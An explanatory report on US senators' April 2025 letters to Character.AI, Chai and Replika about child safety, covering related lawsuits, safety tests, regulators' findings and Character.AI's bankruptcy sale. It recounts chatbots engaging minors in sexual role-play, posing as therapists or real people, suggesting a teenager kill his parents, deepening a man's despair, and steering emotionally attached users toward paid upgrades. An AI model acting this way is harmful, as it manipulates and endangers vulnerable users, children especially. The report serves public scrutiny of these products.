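# The April 2025 Letters from Senators Padilla and Welch to Character.AI, Chai and Replika on Child Safety

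## What prompted the letters and what they asked

On 2 April 2025 two Democratic US senators, Alex Padilla of California and Peter Welch of Vermont, wrote to the chief executives of three companies that make companion chatbots and asked how they protect young users. The companies were Character Technologies (Character.AI), Chai Research (Chai) and Luka (Replika). A 14-year-old boy in Florida had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with Character.AI chatbots. His mother sued Character Technologies that October, and two Texas families sued it in December.

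The senators announced the letters on 3 April, a day after the date they bear, in a press release, Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (2025). CNN's *Senators demand information from AI companion apps following kids' safety concerns, lawsuits* (2025) came out the same day, as the senators had given CNN the letters in advance.

### Companion chatbots and the three products

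A companion chatbot plays a persona, such as a friend, partner or fictional character, and is built for ongoing emotional or social conversation. Like ChatGPT, it runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a conversation plausibly.

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in November 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public the following year. Its users talk to "Characters" modelled on celebrities, fictional people or types such as a job interviewer. They can also make their own by entering a name, a description and a definition, and can share the result. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, reported that users had made millions of these bots, some imitating parents, girlfriends or therapists. Company spokesperson Chelsea Harrison said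 in The Washington Post's *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* (2024) that Character.AI was building AI entertainment and was not one of the firms connecting people to AI companions.

Chai is a close competitor. CHAI (2025) dates its launch to 2021 and describes the product as a platform for user-generated AI. Users pick or build chatbots with traits that, in The Washington Post's examples, range from "agreeable" to "toxic" and "violent". Replika is older and puts more emphasis on a lasting relationship with the companion. According to Scientific American, users can choose the kind of relationship, though some options, such as partner or spouse, are open only to paying customers. They can also write a backstory that serves as the companion's memories. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, said in 2024 that a long-term relationship with the app might be a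 friendship or even a "marriage".

### The Florida and Texas lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III died on 28 February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed suit in federal court in Orlando on 22 October. The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) were the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. She included Google because in August 2024 it had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Google has said it played no part in developing Character.AI.

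*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a 21 May ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives the fullest short account of Garcia's allegations. The judge took them as true only to decide whether the case could go on. Garcia alleged that her son downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over, and became dependent on it within a couple of months. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and these exchanges became romantic and sexual. He also talked with a bot that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A real therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but blamed social media, not knowing about the chatbot. Garcia said that her son was exchanging messages with one of the characters shortly before he died.

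Most of Garcia's claims rest on product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective products. She argued that the company had designed the app unsafely, had failed to warn children and parents, and could have made it much safer at little or no extra cost. The defendants responded that the First Amendment's free speech protections barred the claims and that Character.AI was not a "product" in the legal sense. Judge Anne C. Conway dismissed one claim and let the rest proceed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She ruled seven weeks after the senators wrote, so in April 2025 no court had yet decided whether Garcia's case could go forward. Law360 reported that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle the families' suits, before any trial of the facts.

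The Texas families, represented by the same lawyers, filed *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024) on 9 December 2024. One of the two children, J.F., was a 17-year-old with autism who had started using the app at 15. His family alleged that he then isolated himself, lost weight, harmed himself and became violent when his parents cut his screen time. Tech Policy Press quotes their claim that the chatbot persuaded him that limiting him to two hours' free time a day was serious child abuse, and suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable response. The other child, B.R., was 11. Her family said that she had downloaded the app at nine and encountered sexualised conversation on it for two years without their knowledge. The National Law Review's *New Lawsuits Targeting Personalized AI Chatbots Highlight Need for AI Quality Assurance* reports that the families wanted the court to take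 Character.AI offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects.

A Character.AI spokesperson would not discuss the Texas suit but told NPR that teenagers already got a separate model that was less likely to produce sensitive or suggestive content. The families' evidence is strongest on what the chatbots wrote, because Character.AI marks any reply that a user has altered, and the families' lawyers said that none of the chats they cited had been altered. The logs are much weaker evidence that the chatbots caused what followed, since both teenage boys had other difficulties that a defendant could cite.

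### Padilla's earlier questions and the second death

Padilla had raised the subject before April. After the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on children's online safety on 19 February 2025, he sent witnesses questions for the record, which are written questions with published answers. In *Questions for the Record from Senator Alex Padilla* (2025), he asked an identically worded question about character-based chatbots of the lawyer Carrie Goldberg, Stephen Balkam, who heads the Family Online Safety Institute, and John Pizzuro. The senators reused one sentence from it word for word in April: since 2023, "at least two individuals have died by suicide" after extensive conversations with AI chatbots. The documents give the date of the hearing but not of the questions, which senators usually send within a week or two. Balkam cites an article of 6 March, so he answered after that.

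Goldberg wanted Congress to treat the chatbots as commercial products whose makers could not claim protection under Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. She also wanted the industry to explain where the conversations go, how companies use them for training, and which features are designed to keep people engaged. Balkam proposed regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine, an intervention when a user mentions suicide or self-harm, and age assurance (estimating or verifying a user's age) before a chatbot discusses potentially harmful topics.

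Padilla did not name the two people who had died. One is surely Setzer, since the April letters mention "the tragic suicide of a 14-year-old boy". The other is probably a Belgian health researcher in his thirties and father of two, whose death the newspaper La Libre reported in March 2023. His widow said in La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) that he had become consumed by climate anxiety and had spent six weeks in intense conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. Some early headlines blamed ChatGPT, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* lists Eliza as a Chai product.

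The identification is an inference, though a fairly safe one. It explains why the senators counted from 2023, and both The Washington Post and the legal scholar Henry Fraser had paired the same two cases, though the Post called the man Dutch. The Belgian case has the same limits as the lawsuits as evidence about causes. La Libre's reporters read the conversations and found that Eliza almost never contradicted the man and seemed to deepen his worries. His widow was convinced that he would have lived without Eliza. She also said that he had been in crisis a year earlier, before he discovered the chatbot, and that she had urged him then to go to an emergency department.

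### The senators' argument

The three letters appear to be one text with the company's name changed. In the letter to Chai's chief executive, William Beauchamp, which the U.S. Senate (2025) has posted in full, the senators express concern about companion apps "including Chai". Harrison Dupré, in *Senators Demand Safety Records from AI Chatbot Apps as Controversy Grows*, quotes the same sentence from the Character.AI version with "including Character.AI" at the end. KQED's *AI Companions Can Be a Seductive Risk for Teens* attributes the main passages to all three letters, including the one to Luka. Beauchamp's copy also refers to what "your companies" are doing, in the plural. Because of the shared wording, if the second death was the Belgian one, the senators alluded to it in a letter to the company whose chatbot was involved without asking that company about it.

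The senators write that the chatbots' lifelike personas engage children and teenagers "on an emotional level", and that the language models behind them can keep up long, humanlike conversations at any hour. They call what users receive "synthetic attention": streams of expressive messages, flattering and agreeable replies, AI-generated selfies and convincing voice calls. They write that this has already led to "dangerous levels of attachment and unearned trust". The trust is unearned because it comes from a feeling of intimacy rather than from any ability the chatbot has shown. Users who trust a chatbot in this way tell it about their moods, their relationships and sometimes their thoughts of suicide, subjects the senators say chatbots are "wholly unqualified to discuss". The senators see the greatest danger for children, teenagers and people with mental illness, who may not realise that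 they are talking to an AI or may not understand its limits. They therefore ask how the companies train their models to respond when a conversation turns to mental health.

The senators cite no research for any of this. The idea that human-like design leads users to confide in chatbots does have support, some of it from Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas. The Washington Post describes a 2022 Google paper they co-wrote, which warned that people are more apt to confide in human-sounding chatbots even when they know they are talking to AI. That is in slight tension with the senators' worry that users may not realise what they are talking to. Character.AI already displayed a notice under its chats that the user was talking to an AI and should treat everything it said as fiction. If the 2022 warning was right, such a notice does little for users who already know this and confide anyway.

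The last step in the senators' argument, that a bad reply can lead to serious harm, rests on the two deaths, and the senators claim only that these came after long conversations with chatbots. They also leave out the case for the products. An 18-year-old in Texas told the Post that AI companions eased the loneliness she felt because her parents were always at work, and a company could reasonably have cited users like her in its reply.

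### Where "60 to 90 minutes" comes from

The senators cite only one statistic about use in the letters, that the average user spends "approximately 60-90 minutes per day" with the chatbots, and they give no source for it. The most likely source is a Washington Post report that used worldwide phone data from the market research firm Sensor Tower. In September 2024, the average user spent 93 minutes a day on Character.AI and 72 on Chai, which is close to the senators' range.

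Chai has published the same two numbers, but to describe a change over time, saying that its average session grew "from 60 to 90 minutes". That announcement may be later than the letters. Karandeep Anand has since said, as chief executive of Character.AI, that its users average 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*.

The range is about right for two of the three products, but none of these figures covers Replika. It is also an average over users of all ages. Because the senators put it in the same sentence as the statement that "young people are accessing your products", a reader could easily mistake it for the time children spend on them. The Decoder's headline makes this mistake with Anand's figure.

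### The four questions

The senators asked for "detailed responses" to four numbered questions.

1. **Safety measures and their efficacy.** Each company was to list its current and past safety measures, with a timeline, and to supply any studies or test results on how widely users adopted them and how well they worked. A full answer would date every measure, including abandoned ones, and attach numbers to each. For a pop-up that refers users to a suicide prevention line, the useful numbers are how often it appears when it should, how often it fails to, and what users do next. For a parental report, which Character.AI had announced only the week before, the number is the share of teenage accounts with a parent attached. The dates matter because, as Harrison Dupré notes, Character.AI had repeatedly promised new protections after controversies. The request for test results was not unrealistic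 either. Chai had studied the chat preferences of tens of thousands of users in order to keep them in the app longer, and a company that can measure engagement on that scale can presumably measure whether a safety feature works.

2. **Training data.** The senators wanted a description of the data behind the models and of how it affects the chance that a user meets age-inappropriate or other sensitive material. A full answer would cover the original text, what the company filtered out, whether users' own chats go back into training (and whether minors' chats do), and how often the finished model produces sexual or self-harm content in tests that imitate a young user. Part of this might be beyond a company's knowledge. Garcia alleged that Character.AI had stopped building its own models and was adapting free ones from developers such as Meta, in which case the company could describe its own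 additions but perhaps not the data underneath.

3. **Safety staff.** The companies were to say who makes decisions about safety, how many people work on it, and when they joined, with separate figures for strategic hires, line staff and contractors. A full answer needs a name or a post and a headcount by date. The breakdown would keep a company from counting a large pool of outside moderators as if they had a say in the design. The question is a pointed one for a small firm: in 2025 Chai described itself as having a team of 11 engineers and 2 million daily users.

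4. **The wellbeing of people who do safety work.** This question concerns the staff who enforce policies, label data (mark examples of harmful text so that a model or filter can learn from them) and carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. The senators asked what systems protect them, given what they have to read. A full answer would describe counselling, limits on exposure, and whether contractors get the same support. Of the four questions it has the least to do with children, but a company cannot answer it well without revealing whether anyone does this work at all.

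### What the letters left out

The senators set no deadline and asked only for "prompt responses". They did not ask how many minors use each product. Fortune (2025) later reported a finding by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, but that figure covers the whole market rather than any one of the three apps. The senators also did not ask how the companies establish a user's age, although Balkam recommended age assurance in his reply to Padilla. A company could mention age checks as a safety measure in answering the first question, but it did not have to. The letters also did not ask how many users had expressed suicidal thoughts, how many of those users were children, or how many injuries and deaths the company knew of. A company could therefore answer all four questions completely without telling the senators how many children were at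 risk.

The companies did not have to answer the letters. Under Senate rules, committees have the power to subpoena documents and witnesses, and anyone who defies a committee's subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress or a lawsuit to enforce it. Padilla and Welch signed as individual senators, and they could not have issued a subpoena by themselves because they were Democrats in the minority and Republicans chaired the committees. Harrison Dupré called the letter "exploratory". The Judiciary Committee publishes witnesses' answers to questions for the record, such as those Padilla asked in February, but a reply to a senator's letter goes to the senator's office, which can keep it private.

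## Character.AI: its reply, its changes and its bankruptcy

Character Technologies' only public response to the letters is a statement that its head of communications, Chelsea Harrison, gave to CNN for the story of 3 April 2025. Harrison said that the company took users' safety "very seriously", welcomed working with lawmakers and was "in contact with the offices" of both senators. No written reply to the four questions appears to be public, though the company may have sent one or discussed the questions with the senators' staff by telephone. Harrison's statement makes some exchange likely but doesn't indicate what it covered.

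Much information has since come out from other sources, mostly lawsuits, outside tests and a bankruptcy. It partly answers the first question but barely addresses the other three.

### Safeguards, and whether they work

The first question asked for a dated list of safety measures. The company's announcements and the press coverage supply most of one.

| Measure | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
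| Crisis pop-up | October 2024 | Directs users who mention suicide or self-harm to a national helpline |
| Separate model for teenagers | In use by December 2024 | Is meant to produce less sensitive or suggestive content |
| Weekly email to parents | Late March 2025 | Reports a teenager's screen time and most-used characters |
| Age assurance | From October 2025 | Checks whether a user is under 18 |
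| End of open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | Leaves teenagers with structured features such as guided stories |
| Further measures | 2026 | Point users in distress to support, add monitoring of conversations, let users block one another |

The senators also wanted adoption figures and test results. The company described features but gave no figures in the statements about these measures reported by CNN and by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

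Common Sense Media tested Character.AI and published a risk assessment on 10 April 2025, eight days after the date on the letters. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a state lawsuit against the company and its founders, quotes the assessment's finding that the chatbots "lack effective guardrails to prevent harmful content". The guardrails were weakest in voice mode, where teenagers could easily get explicit sexual role-play. Kentucky adds that chatbots sometimes tell users they are real people, which undercuts the company's notice that everything the chatbots say is fiction.

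A larger test followed in September 2025. ParentsTogether Action, a US parents' advocacy group, ran it with another child-safety group, the Heat Initiative. Adult researchers used Character.AI accounts registered to children and talked to 50 chatbots for a total of 50 hours. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. They classed 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation and addiction, 98 as violence or harm to self or others, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism and hate speech. Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, replied that the company was reviewing the report but could not comment on the design of the tests because nobody had consulted it before publication.

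An ordinary teenager would probably not encounter a harmful exchange every five minutes, because the researchers chose the chatbots, took part in the conversations and decided what counted as harmful. The counts also cover only child accounts, so they cannot test the company's only claim for the teenage model, that it was "less likely" than the adult one to produce suggestive content. But a safeguard for children has to work even when a child picks a risky character and keeps talking. The teenage model, the pop-up and the parental emails had all been in place for months, and the researchers still recorded many harmful exchanges.

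There is less evidence on the pop-up. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, and her parents sued the company in September 2025. Kentucky cites a report by the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that she said in her chats 55 times that she intended to end her life, and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help. She died almost a year before the company announced the pop-up, so her case cannot show how well it works. The only evidence of that is a small test by *60 Minutes*, whose researchers got the help message, clicked past it and carried on with the conversation.

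### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character Technologies announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). The ban went much further than any of the company's earlier measures, though teenagers could still use the app to make videos, stories and streams.

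The company phased the change in. It immediately capped teenagers' chat at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap before the cutoff, according to Particle.news' *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Minors by Nov. 25*. It also introduced age-assurance tools and brought in an outside firm, Persona, to verify ages. Kentucky alleges that the app had until then accepted whatever birth date a user typed in. The teenage model had therefore protected only children who gave their real age. The company also promised to set up and fund an independent AI Safety Lab to study the safety of AI entertainment.

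Character Technologies called these "extraordinary steps" and "more conservative than our peers" (quoted in Giella), and said it believed they were right. Fortune (2025) reports that the company hoped to set a "precedent that prioritizes teen safety". The announcement also said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content controls worked perfectly. This was a real change from the company's earlier measures, which had tried to make conversations safe by filtering them or telling parents about them. The company was now acting on the possibility that long, intimate conversation with a chatbot could be bad for a teenager whatever the chatbot said, which is close to what Padilla and Welch had argued in April.

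No evidence ties the decision to their letters, however. Bloomberg Tax mentions growing pressure from lawmakers, which could include the two senators, and a raft of lawsuits. But the letters were almost seven months old, and in September alone the company had faced the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, new suits by families in Colorado and New York, the ParentsTogether test, and a letter from Disney demanding that it stop using Disney characters. Any of these is at least as plausible a cause as the senators' letters.

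Critics doubted that the ban would keep children out. Kentucky's lawyers wrote in January 2026 that the company's age assurance was ineffective and that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date. They also alleged that Stories, the feature that teenagers could still use, depicted explicit relationships and violence. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but the *60 Minutes* researchers offer some support for the claim about false birth dates. They too got in with a false age after the company had announced its changes, though Kentucky does not specify whether the cutoff had passed by then. Character Technologies declined an interview with the programme and said in a statement that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". That statement does not address false birth dates. It would have been more useful to give the share of under-18s whom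 the age checks catch, which is the sort of figure the senators had requested.

### Training data and safety staff

On the second question, the public record contains little beyond allegations. Kentucky alleges that the models were trained on "vast, uncurated internet data sets", and argues that this made harmful or adult output a known risk. The phrase would fit the raw data used for most large language models, and it does not account for any filtering the company did afterwards. Garcia gives a different account, claiming that the company had moved to adapting other developers' models. No court has tested either account. Kentucky also alleges that the company stores users' chats, declared ages and session data, and uses them for analytics, personalisation and making money, but it does not list training among those uses. It remains unknown whether children's conversations were used to train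 the models, which is the part of the question that matters most to parents.

The company had partly answered the third question before the senators asked it. In October 2024 it announced that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy, and had added engineers to work on safety, but it gave none of the headcounts that the senators later requested. Ruoti replied to ParentsTogether as head of trust and safety.

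Character.AI seems to have given no public answer to the fourth question, about the wellbeing of people who do safety work. The material ParentsTogether logged in 50 hours gives some idea of what a moderator or red-teamer on this product would have to read. It is not known how the company supported such people or whether it employed many of them.

### The settlement and Kentucky's lawsuit

A trial might have made some of these answers public, but on 7 January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia, and the federal court in Florida dismissed her case. The parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement also covered other families who had sued. Miller's *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case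 over chatbot safety* (2026) contrasts the two companies with the social media firms, which chose to fight similar claims in court.

The parties did not disclose the settlement's terms, so the public does not know what the families received, whether either company accepted any responsibility, or whether Character Technologies promised to change its product. Because of the settlement, no jury would decide whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths, and the company's staff would not have to testify in open court about their safety testing.

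Kentucky filed its lawsuit the next day, 8 January. Its lawyers blacked out large parts of the complaint before releasing it, including a passage in the section on age checks that begins "As of March 2025", the month before the senators wrote. The state evidently has internal company material relevant to the senators' questions, but the public cannot read it for now.

### Bankruptcy, and the move to Disney

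Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. The company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg.

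*Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article that draws on Reuters, lists the reasons Character.AI gave for its bankruptcy: lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny, the cost of AI specialists and computing power, and a business model that had never become profitable. After Google hired its founders in 2024, the company lost $8 million to $9 million a month, because staff and computing cost far more than advertising and subscriptions brought in. With losses that large, it would probably have been in trouble even without the child-safety cases, though the threat of further claims probably made it harder to find investors.

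Disney made the first bid, offering $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the company's technology. It was the "stalking horse", the bidder whose early offer sets the minimum for other bids. The licence did not cover the app or users' data. A year earlier, Disney had complained that Character.AI's chatbots were in some cases "sexually exploitive" and were damaging Disney's reputation.

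Stenlund, citing Reuters, reports that 66 of the company's 86 employees, including the former chief executive, had also gone to Disney, which was expected to pay them $180 million over three years. *Disney хоче найняти більшість працівників збанкрутілого стартапу Character.AI* (Сизов, 2026) gives consistent figures from a court filing. Disney had agreed to offer jobs to at least 60 people, at about $60 million a year in total.

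Any headcount the company gave the senators in 2025 is therefore badly out of date. The reports do not break the 66 down by role, so it is unclear how many worked on safety, or whether any of those are among the 20 who stayed. BNN Bloomberg reports that Disney promised to help run the platform during the transition, using staff it had hired from Character.AI. Some of the same people may therefore still be doing safety work on the platform, but temporarily and on Disney's payroll.

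### The states' objections and the sale

Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general entered the case with a formal notice that any sale of the business or its assets had to include protections for children and consumers. They alleged that chatbots on the platform had posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct, and encouraged children to use illegal drugs and hide content from their parents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that the notice reserved the states' right to object later but was not itself an objection.

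The states set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. On 5 November the company filed the standard contract for buyers of everything not covered by Disney's licence. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the nine conditions in the contract's 48 pages. Any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving a sale. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge had indicated that he would overrule objections to the sale procedures, including those from the states. One complaint was that Disney's hiring put other bidders at a disadvantage. The judge did not approve the releases from legal liability that Disney and the departed employees had negotiated.

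Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November. The next day, Character Technologies named it as the opening bidder for the app and user data, at $10 million, but tried to keep the identity of the bidder's owner secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid, and that the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

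The attorneys general, who now numbered 42 and included those of California and Vermont, the senators' home states, asked the court to reject the sale. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said Character.AI had more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million were registered to minors. The senators had not asked how many children used Character.AI, and this is the closest public figure. It is probably too low, because for most of the app's life a child could register as an adult.

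Bonta also listed what would be transferred, including chat histories, the profile linked to each chat, and the risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Those scores bear on the senators' first question, because a company that rates its users for risk has at least some of the data it needs to work out how often its chatbots talk to someone in danger and whether its safeguards make any difference.

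Character Technologies announced the auction result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the brand, website, apps and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney got its licence for $20 million. The company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer, and said that chat histories would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts. It also said that no under-18 accounts or their data would go to the new owner.

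That exclusion addresses the states' most serious objection, though perhaps not completely. It can cover only users the company knows are children. The announcement does not mention people who used the app as minors and have since turned 18, who would include many of the teenagers using it when the senators wrote. The sale also includes the AI models, and if the company did train them on children's conversations, removing the children's accounts would not undo that training.

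The sale still needs the court's approval. The judge originally planned to consider it on 3 and 4 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), but the hearing moved to 7 and 8 December. It had not yet taken place when *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reported on the case on 6 December. The company expects to complete both deals around 31 December. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform.

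## Chai and Replika: what is known of their answers and safeguards

Neither Chai Research nor Luka immediately responded when CNN asked for comment on the letters in April 2025. No written reply from either company to the senators appears to be public, though either may have replied privately.

Both companies have answered questions similar to the senators' from foreign regulators that could penalise them. Australia's online safety regulator questioned Chai in October 2025, and Italy's data protection authority questioned Luka, Replika's developer, in 2023. These inquiries are the best guide to what the companies might have told the senators. The regulators applied different laws and examined different years, so the inquiries don't show which app is safer.

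### What Chai told Australia's regulator

On 16 October 2025 the Australian regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to Chai, Character Technologies and the makers of two other companion chatbots, Chub AI and Nomi. The notices required the companies to explain how they had protected children between 1 July and 30 September 2025. Companies that ignore such notices risk civil penalties, according to eSafety. The questions overlapped with three of the senators' four, covering safety measures, training data and safety staff. eSafety published the results in March 2026 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

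In their press release, the senators credited Chai with adding "crisis-intervention features" but called their reliability "unclear". Chai's answers suggest that these features did little. In the three months under review, Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. When it flagged a message as inappropriate, it switched to a different model that it had trained to tell the user so, even if the user was a teenager who had just confided in the chatbot.

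Some doubt remains, because eSafety defined self-harm material as content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. A message in which a user only admits to suicidal thoughts might not count, and Chai may have handled such messages differently. Chai may also have withdrawn the features the senators had in mind. But Character.AI, answering the same question, reported that it did point users to support.

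Chai also did not check the output of every model it used. This is a serious gap in a companion chatbot, because a harmless message can still get a harmful reply. After the Belgian man's death in 2023, much of the concern was about what a Chai chatbot had written to him.

Chai received few complaints from users. Over the three months it confirmed 504 reports of pornography worldwide, 28 about self-harm and 8 about child sexual exploitation, compared with 3,164, 642 and 1,527 at Character.AI. Twenty-eight reports about self-harm is very few for an app that claimed 2 million daily users in 2025, probably because people rarely report a conversation they chose to have. Chai said it removed reported images of these kinds and banned the accounts responsible. But it did not tell eSafety that it passed child abuse material on to the police or to the US clearing house for such reports, as American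 companies are legally required to do.

None of the four companies had robust age assurance. They relied on app store ratings, the age users gave at sign-up, or both. In a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, eSafety found that 1% had used Chai and 5% had used Character.AI. One percent of the country's 2.5 million children of that age would be about 25,000. This estimate is rough because it rests on about 20 children in the sample, but it confirms the senators' premise that minors were using Chai.

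eSafety found that Chub AI and Nomi had no staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation. It did not say this of Chai, which implies that Chai had at least one such person. It also named only Chub AI and Nomi as failing to red-team all their models. The topics eSafety lists for its notices do not include the senators' fourth question, on the wellbeing of safety staff.

After it received the notice, Chai began redirecting messages linked to certain harms in real time and upgraded its system for user reports. It has also restricted free access, so users must pay for a subscription to chat, according to eSafety. A paywall will keep out some children, particularly younger ones, but a teenager with a bank card or a parent's app store account can get past it. eSafety listed the paywall separately from the age-assurance improvements it credited to Character.AI and Nomi.

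Australian law now requires more than this. Under codes that took effect shortly before the March 2026 report, a companion chatbot must either be unable to produce sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate content or use appropriate age assurance. It must also offer crisis and mental health information. A company that defies a direction to comply faces penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

### The complaint about Replika's marketing and design

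The senators' press release also said that Chai and Replika had "recently been named in consumer protection complaints", but did not identify the complaints. The one about Replika is almost certainly a complaint that three advocacy groups filed with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 28 January 2025. Harrison Dupré made the same connection when she covered the letters, but she named no complaint against Chai, and it is unclear which one the senators meant.

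The three groups were the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project. They alleged violations of the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to Encode. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint Over AI Chatbot* (2025), they accused Luka of advertising that promised therapeutic benefits with no clinical evidence, misstated scientific research, and used testimonials from users who did not exist. The groups also alleged that Luka aimed several advertisements at teenagers and that Replika remained popular with them despite its age gate, which asks for a date of birth at sign-up.

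The rest of the complaint was about how Replika works. Users write many of Chai's characters, but Luka's software generates each Replika user's companion, so Luka has more direct control over how it behaves. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that the companion keeps a "diary" of its supposed thoughts and feelings. The groups alleged that Luka used this intimacy to sell subscriptions. They said companions would send blurred "romantic" images that led to an offer of the premium version when clicked, and would bring up upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments.

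These were allegations, and Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. The claims about advertising are the easiest to check, because the FTC could compare the advertisements with the research they cited. The evidence on teenagers is thinner. Sam Hiner, head of the Young People's Alliance, told Chow that many got around the app's safeguards, but gave no figure. Chow also cites some studies that found companion apps could support people and others that linked them to addiction and greater social anxiety offline.

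The FTC did not have to act on the complaint. Chow thought the agency's response was hard to predict because its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued against regulating targeted advertising based on the emotions it provokes.

### What Luka told the Italian authority

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had by then been dealing with Replika for two years. Its emergency order of 2 February 2023, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), barred Luka from processing the data of users in Italy. Press tests had shown the chatbot giving children wholly unsuitable replies. The authority found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who said they were underage.

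Luka blocked the app in Italy and then wrote to the Garante several times to get the order lifted. The Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), summarises these letters, which contain much of what Padilla and Welch later requested.

Luka described filters that looked for words and patterns associated with self-harm, insults or murder. When a filter found a match, the chatbot would change the subject or offer self-help resources. Luka had also put romantic content behind a paywall and turned off sexually explicit conversation for anyone who joined after 1 February 2023. It said people reviewed the models and the filters. But the decision contains no figures from Luka on how often the filters caught what they should, which is the most important part of the senators' first question.

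Luka was more forthcoming about training data. It refined its language model with users' reactions to messages (such as "love" or "offensive"), their ratings of whole conversations, and "snippets" of conversations that gave context to the reactions and ratings. Luka said that it removed names and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets, and that it therefore did not use personal data to develop the model. It also said that it used open-source data sets designed to make models safer. This answer covers how Luka adapted its model, but not the text on which the model was first trained. Little was stopping minors from chatting with Replika at the time, and if any did, pieces of their conversations could have gone into its training.

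The letters say little about safety staff beyond the creation of a "trust and safety programme", and the authority's summary does not mention staff wellbeing. Luka's statements also need some caution, because it claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands but didn't give its name or address, and the Garante found no evidence that it existed. Such an establishment would have made the Dutch regulator the lead authority in the case.

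### Whether the age checks worked

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met six conditions, most of them about keeping minors out or handling data properly. Luka replied on 14 July that it had met them all. The Garante later tested the measures itself and reported the results in its April 2025 decision.

| What Luka said it had done in July 2023 | What the Garante found in April 2025 |
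|---|---|
| Put an age gate on every registration page | Users could change their date of birth after signing up, and nobody checked. A child who had lied to register could enter a real age and keep the account |
| Made anyone who failed the age gate wait 24 hours before trying again | The wait did not apply in a browser's incognito mode, where a new date of birth and another email address, even a fictitious one, were enough |
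| Analysed users' language and sent those who identified themselves as minors back to the age gate | Only an unambiguous statement of being under 18 had any effect, and the app then asked the user to confirm being over 18 |
| Let users flag inappropriate replies | The feature existed, but the authority could not establish what happened after a user flagged something |

These findings, dated 10 April 2025, eight days after the letters, come close to the efficacy data the senators wanted. They show how users could get past the checks, but not how many children did. All the checks also relied on what users said about themselves, so even if they had worked perfectly, a 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth at the first attempt and never mentioned being 15 would have got in.

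### What an adults-only rule settles

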